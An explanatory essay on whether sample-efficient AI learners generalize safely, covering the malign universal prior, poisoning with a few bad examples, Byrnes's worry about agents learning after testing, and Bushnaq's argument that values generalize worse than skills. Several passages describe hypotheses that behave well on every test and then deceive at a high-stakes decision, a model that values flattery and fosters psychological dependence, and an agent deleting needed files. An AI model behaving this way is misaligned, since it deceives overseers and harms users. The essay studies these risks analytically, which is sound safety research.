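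OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some reason to take the gap seriously. It describes an attempt to shape a model's tendencies at an intermediate stage of training by having it learn from "aligned" or "misaligned" documents. The choice of documents affected the model's alignment scores on tests close to the training material, but the difference shrank as the tests moved further away, and the two versions scored about the same on more realistic conversations and agent tasks. These are early results from one model and one method, and they don't show whether the model could still tell good behaviour from bad on the distant tests. Millidge's argument is mainly about that ability, so it could be right even though the training had so little effect on what the model did in those tests.

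## The case that sample-efficient learners are more dangerous

A learner that needs few examples relies mostly on its prior. This saves data when the prior matches the teacher's concepts. But if the prior is wrong, a few examples may not be enough to correct it, and the learner can act on the wrong rule with complete confidence.

### When the prior is wrong

Suppose a developer uses a handful of examples to teach an agent to delete files that nobody needs any more. In the examples, every unneeded file has gone unopened for a year. "Delete files unopened for a year" fits the examples as well as the intended concept does, and its description is shorter because it doesn't mention anyone's needs. If it is 20 bits shorter, and the prior halves for each extra bit, the unintended hypothesis starts 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, to 1 ahead. By the log-odds rule, examples on which the two hypotheses agree don't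 change that lead. Only a discriminating example reduces it, such as a will that nobody has opened for a year but the family still needs.

The number of discriminating examples a learner needs to reject the unintended hypothesis depends on how often it assumes examples are mislabelled. If it assumes they never are, one contradictory example is enough. If it assumes random mistakes occur 1% of the time, each discriminating example is 99 times as probable under the intended concept as under the rival, which provides log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, of evidence. Three such examples provide 19.9 bits, just short of the 20 required, so the learner needs a fourth.

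| Assumed rate of mislabelling | Evidence from each discriminating example | Examples needed to overturn a 20-bit lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 1 |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 4 |
| 10% | 3.2 bits | 7 |
| 25% | 1.6 bits | 13 |
| 40% | 0.58 bits | 35 |

These numbers are small, but discriminating examples may be rare. If one file in a thousand is discriminating, ten files picked at random have only a 1% chance of including one. A hundred thousand files would include about a hundred, enough to overturn the lead at any error rate in the table. A network that needs a hundred thousand examples has therefore probably been trained on discriminating files by the time it works well. The efficient learner works well on ordinary files after ten examples, and its developer may deploy it before it has been trained on any discriminating ones.

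The developer could still show the efficient learner the other 99,990 files, and with the same data it has no obvious reason to do worse than a gradient-trained network. The danger in this argument comes from stopping early, which efficiency tempts developers to do. A developer who saves a lot on data could use some of the savings to search for cases where plausible rules disagree.

The best reply is that a fast learner also learns quickly from corrections. Stopping the agent one to four times when it is about to do something like delete the will may be enough. In a gradient-trained network, one correction is a small step among thousands, and the network may just memorize it. Fast correction could be a large advantage in practice, but it depends on someone noticing the mistake in time.

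The learner may also patch its rule instead of dropping it. A rich set of hypotheses includes "delete files unopened for a year, except wills". If each exception adds ten bits, as "except 32" did in the number game, the patched rule is still ten bits shorter than the intended concept after the first correction, which makes it 1,024 times as probable. A second exception of a different kind makes the two equally probable, and a third makes the intended concept more probable. Three corrections is very few by the standards of gradient training, but each may come only after something irreplaceable has been lost.

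### Learning after the checks are over

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects future systems to learn quickly and continually from their own experience, and he worries about what happens after developers finish testing them. Language models get much of their behaviour from imitating human writing. An agent that learns by trial and error would rely less on imitation, so it might pick up fewer human habits along with its skills.

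Byrnes's 2025 argument starts from three ingredients of open-ended progress: producing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. They receive no new data, and for most of history they had no software to check their proofs, but they can tell which ideas are coherent. An AI system with the same ability could keep acquiring concepts and options that its developers never tested.

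Its skills would survive this because failures expose mistakes about how things work, as when a bridge collapses because its builder had a false belief about bridges, and the learner can then correct them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent pessimists about AI, had earlier argued that nothing similar corrects a goal that matched the developers' goal in every case they tested but differs elsewhere.

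Byrnes illustrates this with a fable about a designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them hunger, a fear of injury and a liking for views from high places, where they can spot food and danger. She tests them in Africa, finds they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they take contraceptives, drink Coca-Cola and admire the views in video games without leaving the house. They still have the drives she gave them, but they have invented options her test didn't include.

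The more sample-efficient an agent is, the more it can change between tests. Suppose an agent has ten thousand relevant experiences a month and its developers test it monthly. If it needs a thousand experiences to form a new concept, it forms about ten concepts between tests. If it needs only ten experiences, it could form a thousand concepts, and the same test would have to cover a hundred times as many.

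One reply is Millidge's view that values generalize further than skills. Almost everyone opposes a super-plague, including people with no idea how to make one, and an agent that had learned such preferences could apply them to each new option. Byrnes agrees that a robust wish to be helpful could guide an agent through many kinds of situations, but he doubts that the wish would stay robust while the agent kept revising the concepts it was framed in.

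Ev also installed only a few crude drives and then stayed away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can train a system on an enormous written record of what people approve of, look inside it, and keep watching after release. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a considerable difference, but he expects people to hand over more and more of the work to AI. He is mostly pessimistic, though he admits that he doesn't know.

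We can't tell from a fable and one species' history how likely any of this is. Byrnes also wrote that the public models of the time couldn't do all three things to a significant degree, partly because what they worked out in a conversation didn't change their permanent knowledge. That gap has since narrowed. Frieder's game-playing agents keep what they learn, though only in files that a person can read.

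Byrnes's argument is mainly about agents that keep learning without close supervision. Learning quickly makes that problem worse but doesn't cause it. Developers could switch learning off, as Wynn and colleagues did before their final test, and release a very efficient learner in the state they tested. That would remove much of what makes such a learner valuable, so Byrnes doubts that people will accept this limit for long.

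### The malign universal prior

The extreme case of a sample-efficient learner is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is Bayesian program induction without any limits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that some universal computer U can run, and it gives a string of bits x the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused code to a shorter one.) To predict what follows 0101, the learner compares M(01010) with M(01011). No real computer can calculate M exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that has gone quiet will ever produce more output.

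The attraction is a guarantee about errors. Suppose the data come from a process that assigns probability P(x) to each string, and the shortest program for that process is K bits long. That program is one of the hypotheses, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᴷ P(x), and therefore

$$-\log_2 M(x)\;\le\;-\log_2 P(x)+K$$

The left side is the learner's total loss on the sequence, and the first term on the right is the loss of someone who knew the true process from the start. The difference never exceeds K bits, however long the sequence. Apart from a constant that depends on the choice of U, no computable learner can do better across all computable processes. If sample efficiency were enough for safety, Solomonoff induction should be safe.

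Christiano argued in 2016 that it may be "malign", because much of the weight in M could belong to programs that contain agents with their own aims. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) spells the argument out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs compute entire universes. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes only a few bytes. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might cover the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading bits out of the grid. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The prior charges for length and nothing for running time, so such a program can run for as long as evolution needs.
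2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. Some of them discover that their physics is simple. They realize that their universe must carry weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that whatever happens at certain easily described places in it counts as a prediction.
4. They work out where someone in another universe is about to use the prior for an important decision. They then arrange events at those places to match what that person observes, and each correct prediction raises their program's share of the posterior.
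5. When the decision comes, they change the prediction to get the outcome they want.

Xu argues that a program which predicts accurately and then deceives need not be longer than one which only predicts accurately. The beings arrive at the strategy by reasoning inside a universe that is simple to specify, so the program doesn't have to encode their deception, which adds no bits to its length.

They also have an advantage over honest programs. An honest program needs many bits to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one stream of data from the whole universe, such as the signal from a particular camera on a particular planet. The beings need fewer bits because they consider only places where someone is using the prior to decide something important. Xu guesses that they can ignore all but one universe in a million to a billion, and all but one decision in a thousand. Together, these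 restrictions would save about 30 to 40 bits, a larger advantage than the unintended rule had in the file example. The honest and malign programs agree on every observation until the decision itself.

The guarantee does not rule this out, because it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. With enough data, any program that makes false predictions loses its weight, but it may do harm before then. Giving the true outcome a probability of only one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the loss, so a learner could stay well within the limit and still be badly wrong at the one moment that mattered. In the discussion below Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a commenter makes a similar point about programs with goals, which can delay a false prediction indefinitely. The guarantee also assumes that a computable process produces the data. That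 assumption fails if the world reacts to the predictions of a learner that no computer can run.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), disputes the fourth step. The beings live inside a computable universe, so they can't run the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who does. They can at most simulate people who use some practical substitute. But people with deadlines would choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that has to compute billions of years of galaxies before it outputs anything useful is extremely slow. So the beings can influence the Solomonoff prior but can't reason about it well enough to exploit it, and the substitutes they can reason about penalise slow programs like theirs too heavily for them to have any influence.

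One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government decides whom to trust, and act to win that trust, without building a copy of the government. For nostalgebraist, the question is whether approximate reasoning can safely stand in for exact reasoning here. In some physics problems, a tiny correction changes the answer completely. For example, a theory of air flow around a wing gets the flow badly wrong if it leaves out a very thin layer at the surface. He suspects the malign prior is such a problem, because it involves programs reasoning about a prior that contains those same programs. Nobody has worked out the mathematics in enough detail to show who is right.

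David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes its argument almost entirely without Solomonoff induction. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what its users will observe. Humans ask it whether their president will be happier in ten years to have fought some neighbouring aliens or to have accepted the aliens' territorial demands. By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at a turning point in history takes few resources, so most oracles in its position are probably in simulations. If it concludes that the simulators' values are closer to the aliens', it expects them to show a contented president after a surrender, so it advises surrender.

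This version needs a powerful reasoner, but not an uncomputable prior. The reasoner must model where its observations come from and report probabilities that aren't weighted by the stakes. Matolcsi thinks the lack of weighting is the bigger mistake. A decision matters far more if the world is real than if it is a brief simulation, so users should want probabilities that take this into account. He also concedes that the problem is unlikely to have practical consequences for some time, since truthful oracles are hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

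Wyeth used to reject the whole argument. He thought that if a sound method of inference gave serious weight to the idea of a simulation, people should too, and nobody would be under attack. He partly changed his mind after several conversations at a conference. In Solomonoff induction, observations are a string of bits from outside, with no built-in assumption that a computer, a robot or a brain is receiving them. Under its prior, the data could have come from inside a star. It therefore needs extra bits to specify a fact that any actual reasoner takes for granted, and a hypothesis about simulators who care only about decision-makers can specify that fact in few bits. Wyeth compares this to someone so surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock that he infers a thinking creator.

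Wyeth still has many reservations about the argument. For it to work, the simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have room for a great deal of computation. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The universe under attack must be computable, and its decision-makers must be able to reason about their attackers. A learner that passes through many important moments without interference should also gradually discount the possibility of it. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", though he no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument.

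### From the universal prior to practical learners

Most of the exotic steps in the argument require unlimited computing time and an unrestricted hypothesis space. The handwriting model of Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum builds its hypotheses from pen strokes, so none of them could contain a civilization. A program inducer with a small library and a limit on running time is safe from this danger, though it can still make other mistakes.

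The fourth and fifth steps have a more ordinary counterpart that requires no aliens. A hypothesis can match the intended concept on every example so far and depart from it when the stakes are high, and a perfect record is no evidence against such a hypothesis. The rule about unopened files departs by accident. If a learner's hypotheses are rich enough to include something that pursues goals and can tell a test from real use, the departure could also be deliberate.

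Another part that may carry over concerns learners with a broad but clumsy prior. Xu imagines a programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to give a brief instruction to run ordinary Python, then write the program in Python. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety feature that the clumsy language had and Python lacked. Similarly, the best hypothesis for a learner with a poor prior may itself be a better learner, with its own prior that nobody chose.

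Christiano thinks the malign-prior problem applies to neural networks too, but says it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. If he is right, it counts against broad hypothesis spaces and poor priors in general, and gradient-trained networks have both. An efficient learner with a good prior would be less vulnerable, because a hypothesis that brought its own prior would have less of an advantage. The debate shows that extreme sample efficiency can't guarantee safety by itself, but it gives little reason to think that a practical learner becomes more dangerous as it becomes more efficient.

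### Few bad examples

A learner that can pick up a good rule from five examples can presumably pick up a bad one from five. Suppose a training set of a million examples contains ten bad ones that all point to the same harmful rule. Those ten will barely affect a learner that needs ten thousand examples to form a rule, but they are twice as many as a learner needs if it can form a rule from five. The good examples override the bad ones where the two overlap, but not in a narrow kind of case that the good ones don't cover, such as requests that contain a particular phrase.

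Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset can change its behaviour broadly. Bad examples in a prompt can do the same, but only while the prompt is in context.

A small set of examples is easier to check, but that helps only while developers choose the examples. After release, an agent that keeps learning takes its examples from users, web pages and other software, and nobody carefully vets each one. An attacker who needs only five examples can also make every one of them look convincing.

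A learner could protect itself from bad examples by assuming that more of its examples are wrong. In the table of mislabelling rates, when the intended concept starts 20 bits ahead, it takes four consistent bad examples to overturn it if the learner assumes a 1% error rate, and thirty-five if it assumes 40%. But it takes just as many good examples to overturn a mistaken rule with the same lead, so a learner that is hard to corrupt in this way is equally hard to correct.

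A learner can protect itself better by considering who sent its examples than by doubting all examples equally. The table's figures apply when mistakes are independent, but an attacker chooses examples with a single aim. Suppose the learner allows a 1% chance that a whole batch comes from someone who would send exactly these examples to mislead it. Then the batch can shift the odds by a factor of at most about a hundred, or 6.6 bits, whether it holds five examples or five thousand, which is too little to overturn a 20-bit lead. The same limit applies to an honest user whom the learner trusts no more than that. Her corrections about the will and the tax records would count for 6.6 bits in total, and the agent would go on deleting old files until someone it trusted more intervened.

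## The case that sample efficiency does not decide the matter

Some researchers think that how safely a learner generalizes depends much less on how many examples it needs than on which hypotheses its prior favours and what its supervision actually rewards. Two learners can need equally few examples and still differ completely in both. Optimists and pessimists about sample-efficient learners, by contrast, both expect the number of examples to affect how safely a learner generalizes.

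### Mistakes that the world exposes

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, made this argument in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post he wrote at the company Goodfire AI in August 2026. The post grew out of a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where one participant complained that many AI safety plans assume good behaviour will magically carry over to situations unlike the training data. Another asked whether people have some special "sauce" that lets them learn from little data and generalize well, and whether alignment researchers should look for it.

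Bushnaq replied that such a way of improving generalization probably exists, "but by default it only applies to capabilities, not alignment". This conflicts with Sutskever's suggestion that better generalization might largely solve both problems. Bushnaq thinks a stronger preference for simple rules would make a learner more skilful, but would not increase its chance of wanting what its trainers intended to the same extent.

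Part of his argument is that training rewards skill more reliably than good values. Skill lowers almost any loss, so training builds it even when developers misunderstand their setup. A model accidentally trained on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still ends up knowing more. Good values don't lower loss so generally. A system with something like human empathy, trained on ten million calculus problems, might spend part of its effort considering whether the work was worthwhile, and training would then favour a system with stranger motives and fewer distractions. And if raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, sincerity isn't the simplest rule that fits their ratings.

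The rest of his argument is about what happens after a model acquires a flaw. Suppose a model happens to learn from its training data that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. It follows this habit while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, and the results make no sense, so it finds the error and ignores the habit next time. Suppose instead that the raters were a little too fond of flattery, and the model came to value seeming nice and, where it can, making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire in itself, but it will judge the desire by the values it already has, and no failed simulation will show it that those values are wrong.

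The log-odds rule leads to the same conclusion. The failed simulation is a discriminating example because it is much more probable if the habit is wrong than if it is right. The facts of physics and mathematics are equally probable whether or not the model's values are the intended ones, so they don't change the odds. A sample-efficient learner learns more from each discriminating example, but this doesn't help if it sees none.

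Byrnes relies on a similar asymmetry in his argument about agents that keep learning after testing. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he traces part of the disagreement over whether skills or values generalize further to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Supervision also matters for Bushnaq's argument, because people who feel manipulated complain and companies retrain their models in response. This outside feedback can correct a learner's values as long as someone is watching and the learner hasn't become good at hiding the problem.

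Bushnaq considers whether a model might want to have whatever values its trainers intended, in which case it would treat every complaint as evidence of what those values are. He answers that developers would first have to instil this desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. That is still a smaller task than instilling every value separately, and sample efficiency could help with it.

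One participant thought, like Millidge, that language models already understand human values fairly well. On this view, efficient learning would add little to that understanding, except perhaps a less fragile representation, and would help more in fine-tuning, where developers could check each example. Ideally, fine-tuning would teach the model to tie its behaviour to its existing concept of human values, whereas current models seem to learn many special cases. Another participant objected to dismissing plans in advance because they rely on generalization, since the same attitude would have led people to expect that neural networks don't work at all. It would be better to measure how far good behaviour carries over. Bushnaq's case rests on thought experiments, so it doesn't show how large the gap between skills and values is.

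### Inferring values from behaviour

A machine could try to learn what people value by watching what they do. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to work out those values, however much behaviour the machine sees.

They write π for a person's policy, which is what she would do in every situation. An explanation of it has two parts. A reward function R describes what she wants, and a planner p turns wants into actions, with all her biases and blunders. The explanation fits if

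$$p(R)=\pi$$

The machine observes only π. Imagine a chess player who leaves her queen undefended and loses it. The natural explanation is that she wanted to win and made a mistake, but at least three others fit everything she does:

- She is perfectly rational. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, so she wanted to lose the queen.
- She wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and her planner produces π regardless.
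- She is perfectly anti-rational. Her planner always chooses the worst action by her own lights, and she hates everything she does.

The proof shows that a simplicity prior doesn't rule out these explanations, even though they seem contrived. Suppose the shortest explanation that fits takes K bits. Running it produces her policy π, so a short wrapper around that program can build any of the three, for example by adding "give reward 1 to whatever this program does". The wrapper takes a fixed number of bits, c, which is the same for every person, so each contrived explanation takes at most K + c bits. If the prior halves with each extra bit, the natural explanation starts out at most 2^c times as probable as a contrived one. All of them predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation changes those odds.

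Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the natural explanation is probably longer than the contrived ones, because it has to reproduce everything the person does and also identify which actions were mistakes. A learner that favors short explanations would then initially prefer the contrived ones, and a machine that acted on them could do great harm. For example, under the anti-rational explanation, helping the chess player means giving her the opposite of what she seems to want.

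The usual reply is that modest extra assumptions are enough, and people make them all the time. They assume that others usually get what they want in easy situations, and that a groan after a move suggests a mistake. Suppose a learner assumes that a groan is ten times as likely after a mistake as after an intended move. Each groan then provides log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, of evidence, and seven groans overturn a 20-bit lead. Without such an assumption, groans would not change the odds, because groaning is just more behaviour for the planner to produce.

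The theorem allows this reply because it covers only learners that use behaviour and simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's values, and they attribute this to *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply. It is harder to settle how modest these assumptions are. The assumption that people usually get what they want in easy situations works for chess but not for addiction. Still, a learner that starts with roughly human assumptions could learn someone's values from a few examples, while one that starts without them could fail no matter how much behaviour it observes.

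### When a simpler wrong model wins

Training data can also identify the intended behaviour uniquely and still not produce it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how this could happen with singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models such as neural networks that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory treats each setting of a network's weights as a hypothesis. A solution u, together with the settings close to it, gets a score after n examples of roughly

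$$F_n(u)\approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n$$

Here ℓ(u) is the average loss per example and λ(u) measures complexity. A simple solution has a low λ because it lies in a broad basin, where many nearby parameter settings do about as well. A solution's posterior weight is proportional to e^(−F), so a lower F means more weight. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. A simpler solution can therefore have more posterior weight until n is large, after which the more accurate solution has more.

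Suppose an exact model does just what the data specify, with loss 0 and complexity 50. A simplistic model has loss 0.01 and complexity 10. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Examples | Exact model | Simplistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 345 | 79 |
| 4,000 | 415 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 461 | 192 |
| 42,600 | 533 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 576 | 1,115 |

The simplistic model leads until about 43,000 examples, and its lead grows over the first 4,000. At 10,000 examples, the difference of 268 corresponds to odds of more than 10¹¹⁶ to 1, so the learner would be practically certain of the wrong model even though the data already contain evidence against it.

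With better supervision, the exact model takes the lead much sooner. Suppose the simplistic model's loss comes from the one example in a hundred on which it does badly. If the developer chooses examples so that one in ten is like this, its average loss rises to 0.1 and the exact model takes the lead after about 3,200 examples (assuming the complexities stay the same). A better prior has a similar effect. If the exact model had complexity 15 instead of 50, it would take the lead after about 4,200 examples, and if it were the simpler of the two, it would lead throughout.

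A general gain in efficiency helps less. If both complexities were half as large, the crossing would come at about 19,800 examples. But the learner would also appear to work after fewer examples, so a developer tempted to stop early might stop just as far short of the crossing. The number of examples matters only relative to the other quantities in the formula.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to a model that learns its values from a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications. Even if these documents specify a single way of behaving, there are probably much simpler shortcuts that comply with them in most cases. Compressing a finished model to fit on a phone may make such shortcuts more likely, because compression tends to sacrifice some accuracy for simplicity.

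The evidence that real training behaves this way is limited. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others on small transformers that learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a simpler solution and then moved to a more complex one, as the formula would suggest. But the simpler solution generalized, while the more complex one relied on memorization. Whether a bias towards simplicity helps or hurts depends on whether the intended rule is the simpler one.

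### Gradient descent as approximate Bayesian inference

Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, so how well the theory applies to real networks depends on how alike the two are. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses training with a constant step size. The weights first move towards an optimum and then keep bouncing around it, because each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. With suitable settings, the values they take approximate samples from a Bayesian posterior. This result describes the neighbourhood of one optimum, so it can't be used to predict which of several distant solutions training will reach.

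Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two across whole networks. They typically trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same yes-or-no task, each from different random weights, and stopped training each copy once it classified every training example correctly. They then counted how often each pattern of labels came up across the copies on a set of test examples.

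For comparison, they estimated how often the same patterns would appear if they drew weights at random, without any training, and kept only the networks that fit the training data. This procedure is exactly Bayesian. The prior is the chance that random weights produce a given function, and the likelihood is 1 if the function fits the data and 0 otherwise. Almost no random network fits, so they used a mathematical approximation for very wide networks.

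Mingard and colleagues compared the probability that training finds a given function with that function's Bayesian probability. The two agreed well for several kinds of network, on pictures of digits and clothing and on film reviews. Functions that fitted the training data equally well differed in Bayesian probability by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few with high probability, which were simple and made few errors on test data. They conclude that gradient descent behaves, to a first approximation, like a Bayesian sampler. Most of the inductive bias comes from how the architecture turns weights into functions, while the choice of optimizer and batch size makes smaller differences.

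In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and three colleagues changed the prior by adjusting the spread of the networks' random weights. This moved the networks from an ordered regime, which strongly favours simple functions, towards a chaotic one, which favours them less. On small logical problems, a Bayesian calculation accurately predicted which functions training would find. Networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity could still fit the training data, but they generalized worse when the true function was simple.

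Both studies used small networks and compared functions on test cases much like the training data, so the two procedures could still differ on the unusual cases that matter most for safety. But the results undermine the idea that only Bayesian learners have priors. An ordinary network may need so much data because its architecture gives it a prior that puts little weight on the concepts people want it to learn.

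### Distilling a prior into a network

If the prior is what makes the difference, a network with better starting weights should need fewer examples even if it learns in the same way. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested this on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. (*Nature Communications* published the work in 2025.) An earlier Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi could learn many such languages from ten or fewer strings, because its prior favours languages with short definitions. McCoy and Griffiths transferred this preference to a network in three steps:

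1. They drew a language at random from the Bayesian prior, so that languages with short definitions came up most often.
2. They trained a temporary copy of the network on some strings from that language and tested it on others.
3. They adjusted the starting weights of the original network so that a fresh copy would have done better on the test.

When tested on 56 held-back languages after 25,000 rounds, the network learned almost as efficiently as the Bayesian model. A network with the same design but ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model. The improved network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian model. It could also learn from 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, which the Bayesian model couldn't handle.

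In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used the same method for concepts that short logical formulas can express, such as "green or triangle". They trained a network on 10,000 concepts drawn from the prior of Rational Rules, an earlier Bayesian model of how people learn such concepts. They then tested it on a classic psychology experiment in which people study nine labelled objects and classify sixteen. The network's answers accounted for 95% of the variation in people's answers, against 98% for Rational Rules. A standard network given the same nine objects assigned every object a 52% chance of being in the first category, so it explained none of the variation.

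The method did much worse in another experiment, in which an object belongs to category A if its third and fourth features match. The network learned all eight training objects, with at least 96% confidence in each, but rated the wrong category as more likely for all eight new objects. People and Rational Rules both rated the right category as more likely for all eight. For one object outside category A, people gave a 36% chance that it belonged and the network gave 79%. The network's answers seem to follow the first two features, each of which sorts six of the eight training objects correctly.

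Marinescu and colleagues suspect that the network had practiced on few concepts like this one, because the rule has a long description and therefore a low prior probability. Practice on common concepts made the network efficient in general, but it could still misgeneralize on a rare concept after learning every example it had seen. This pattern would be worrying for human values, which are also unlikely to have a short description.

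*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in the work on formal languages. McCoy and Griffiths had scored each learner on the 25 most frequent strings, many of which usually appear in the training data. Well and colleagues tested longer strings in the language of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the network and the Bayesian model both had perfect scores on the original test. But the Bayesian model had found the rule, which is correct at any length, while the network ended its strings at the right point only up to 38 of each letter. Beyond that it stopped too early, by a growing margin. With 100,000 training strings, its limit rose to 45.

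This comes close to a direct test of whether sample efficiency determines generalization. On the original measure, the two learners did equally well with the same number of examples, yet only one had learned the intended rule. A hundred times more data hardly narrowed the difference. Networks of this type can in principle count, so the design wasn't the obstacle. The network had probably learned an approximation that works for the usual lengths.

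Well and colleagues also deny that the method gives a network a prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian prior affects learning throughout, whereas the distilled prior only sets the starting weights, after which training minimizes the ordinary loss. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data when examples were few. When Well and colleagues extended this to 55 passes, the network overfitted to some degree on all 56 languages. Continued training may therefore remove some of the benefit of good starting weights. If the same holds for values, a network could start out favouring the intended ones and drift away from them as it trains.

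### Safety without human-like concepts

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, questions whether a safe learner needs human-like concepts, as the emphasis on the prior might suggest it does. He wrote his essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* before he joined the company, in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems with alien motives would be catastrophic.

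Carlsmith points to image classifiers, which can misclassify a picture after small changes that would not fool a person. They clearly don't see as people do, but they may still be reliable enough for their purpose. He thinks the same could be true of AI motives. If the good behaviour of current AI systems comes from "a complex tangle of strange alien drives", a similar tangle in more powerful systems might produce behaviour that is as good or better.

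Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a U-shaped pattern that gives some support to the idea that human-like concepts are unnecessary, since the least human-like networks did better than those in the middle. But the most human-like networks did best, so human-like concepts may still be the most likely to work.

The comparison with image classifiers is weaker for systems that search for options. A classifier labels whatever picture comes in, and most pictures are ordinary. An agent may consider many plans and act on the one it rates highest, so it tends to select cases where its ratings are wrong. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but gets a top rating. An agent will almost never find such a plan among ten, but it has a 63% chance of finding at least one among a million. How reliable its concepts need to be therefore depends on how many plans it considers, and on whether a person reviews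 the chosen plan before the agent carries it out.

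## Do people infer the intended concept from a few examples?

Psychologists have used invented words, drawings and puzzles to test how well people learn concepts from a few examples. People do well when someone who shares their concepts picks the examples. They do much worse when they come across examples by chance, or when they avoid cases that would correct their mistakes.

### One Dalmatian or three

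In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) showed 22 university students pictures of one or three "feps", a made-up word, and asked them to pick out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. If the only example is a Dalmatian, "fep" could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. The table uses dogs as the example, but its percentages are averages across animals, vegetables and vehicles.

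| Examples of a "fep" | Share of other breeds of dog chosen | Share of other animals chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | 76% | 9% |
| Three Dalmatians | 16% | 1% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% |

After seeing one Dalmatian as an example, most students guessed that the word meant "dog". After seeing three, they guessed "Dalmatian", because it would be a strange coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians if the word covered every breed (the size principle again).

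Children aged three and four did much the same with real toys. After one example they chose 31% of the toys at the "other breeds" level, and after three they chose 13%. In a follow-up, some children heard one toy named three times, and others heard three similar toys named once each. The first group chose 40% of the toys at the "other breeds" level and the second chose 6%, so the children were responding to the number of different examples, not to how often they heard the word. Children were less ready than adults to extend a word from one Dalmatian to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from experience that new words usually name categories at the level of "dog", which would mean that people learn part of the bias that makes them efficient.

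A learner who makes the narrower guess assumes something about how someone chose the examples, because, as Jenkins (2015) points out, no number of Labradors can rule out the possibility that "fep" means dogs in general.

In *Learning Words*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected a simpler cause, that people who see three Dalmatians side by side can compare them and notice exactly what they have in common. When the examples appeared together, adults chose 48% of the other breeds after one example and 11% after three. When the examples appeared one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and adults chose 31% after one and 53% after three. Even six examples shown this way didn't narrow the meaning people gave the word. People usually meet examples of a word at different times and places, so this result suggested the effect might occur only in the laboratory.

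Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the reversal to the order of the trials. Spencer and colleagues had also changed this, so that people saw three Dalmatians before they saw one. In 12 experiments with 600 people, Lewis and Frank varied both the order and whether the three examples appeared together or one at a time. When the single example came first, three examples narrowed the meaning strongly either way, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations. When the three came first, the effect vanished or reversed. Lewis and Frank think people who have just seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth, but they have only a speculative explanation for the reversal.

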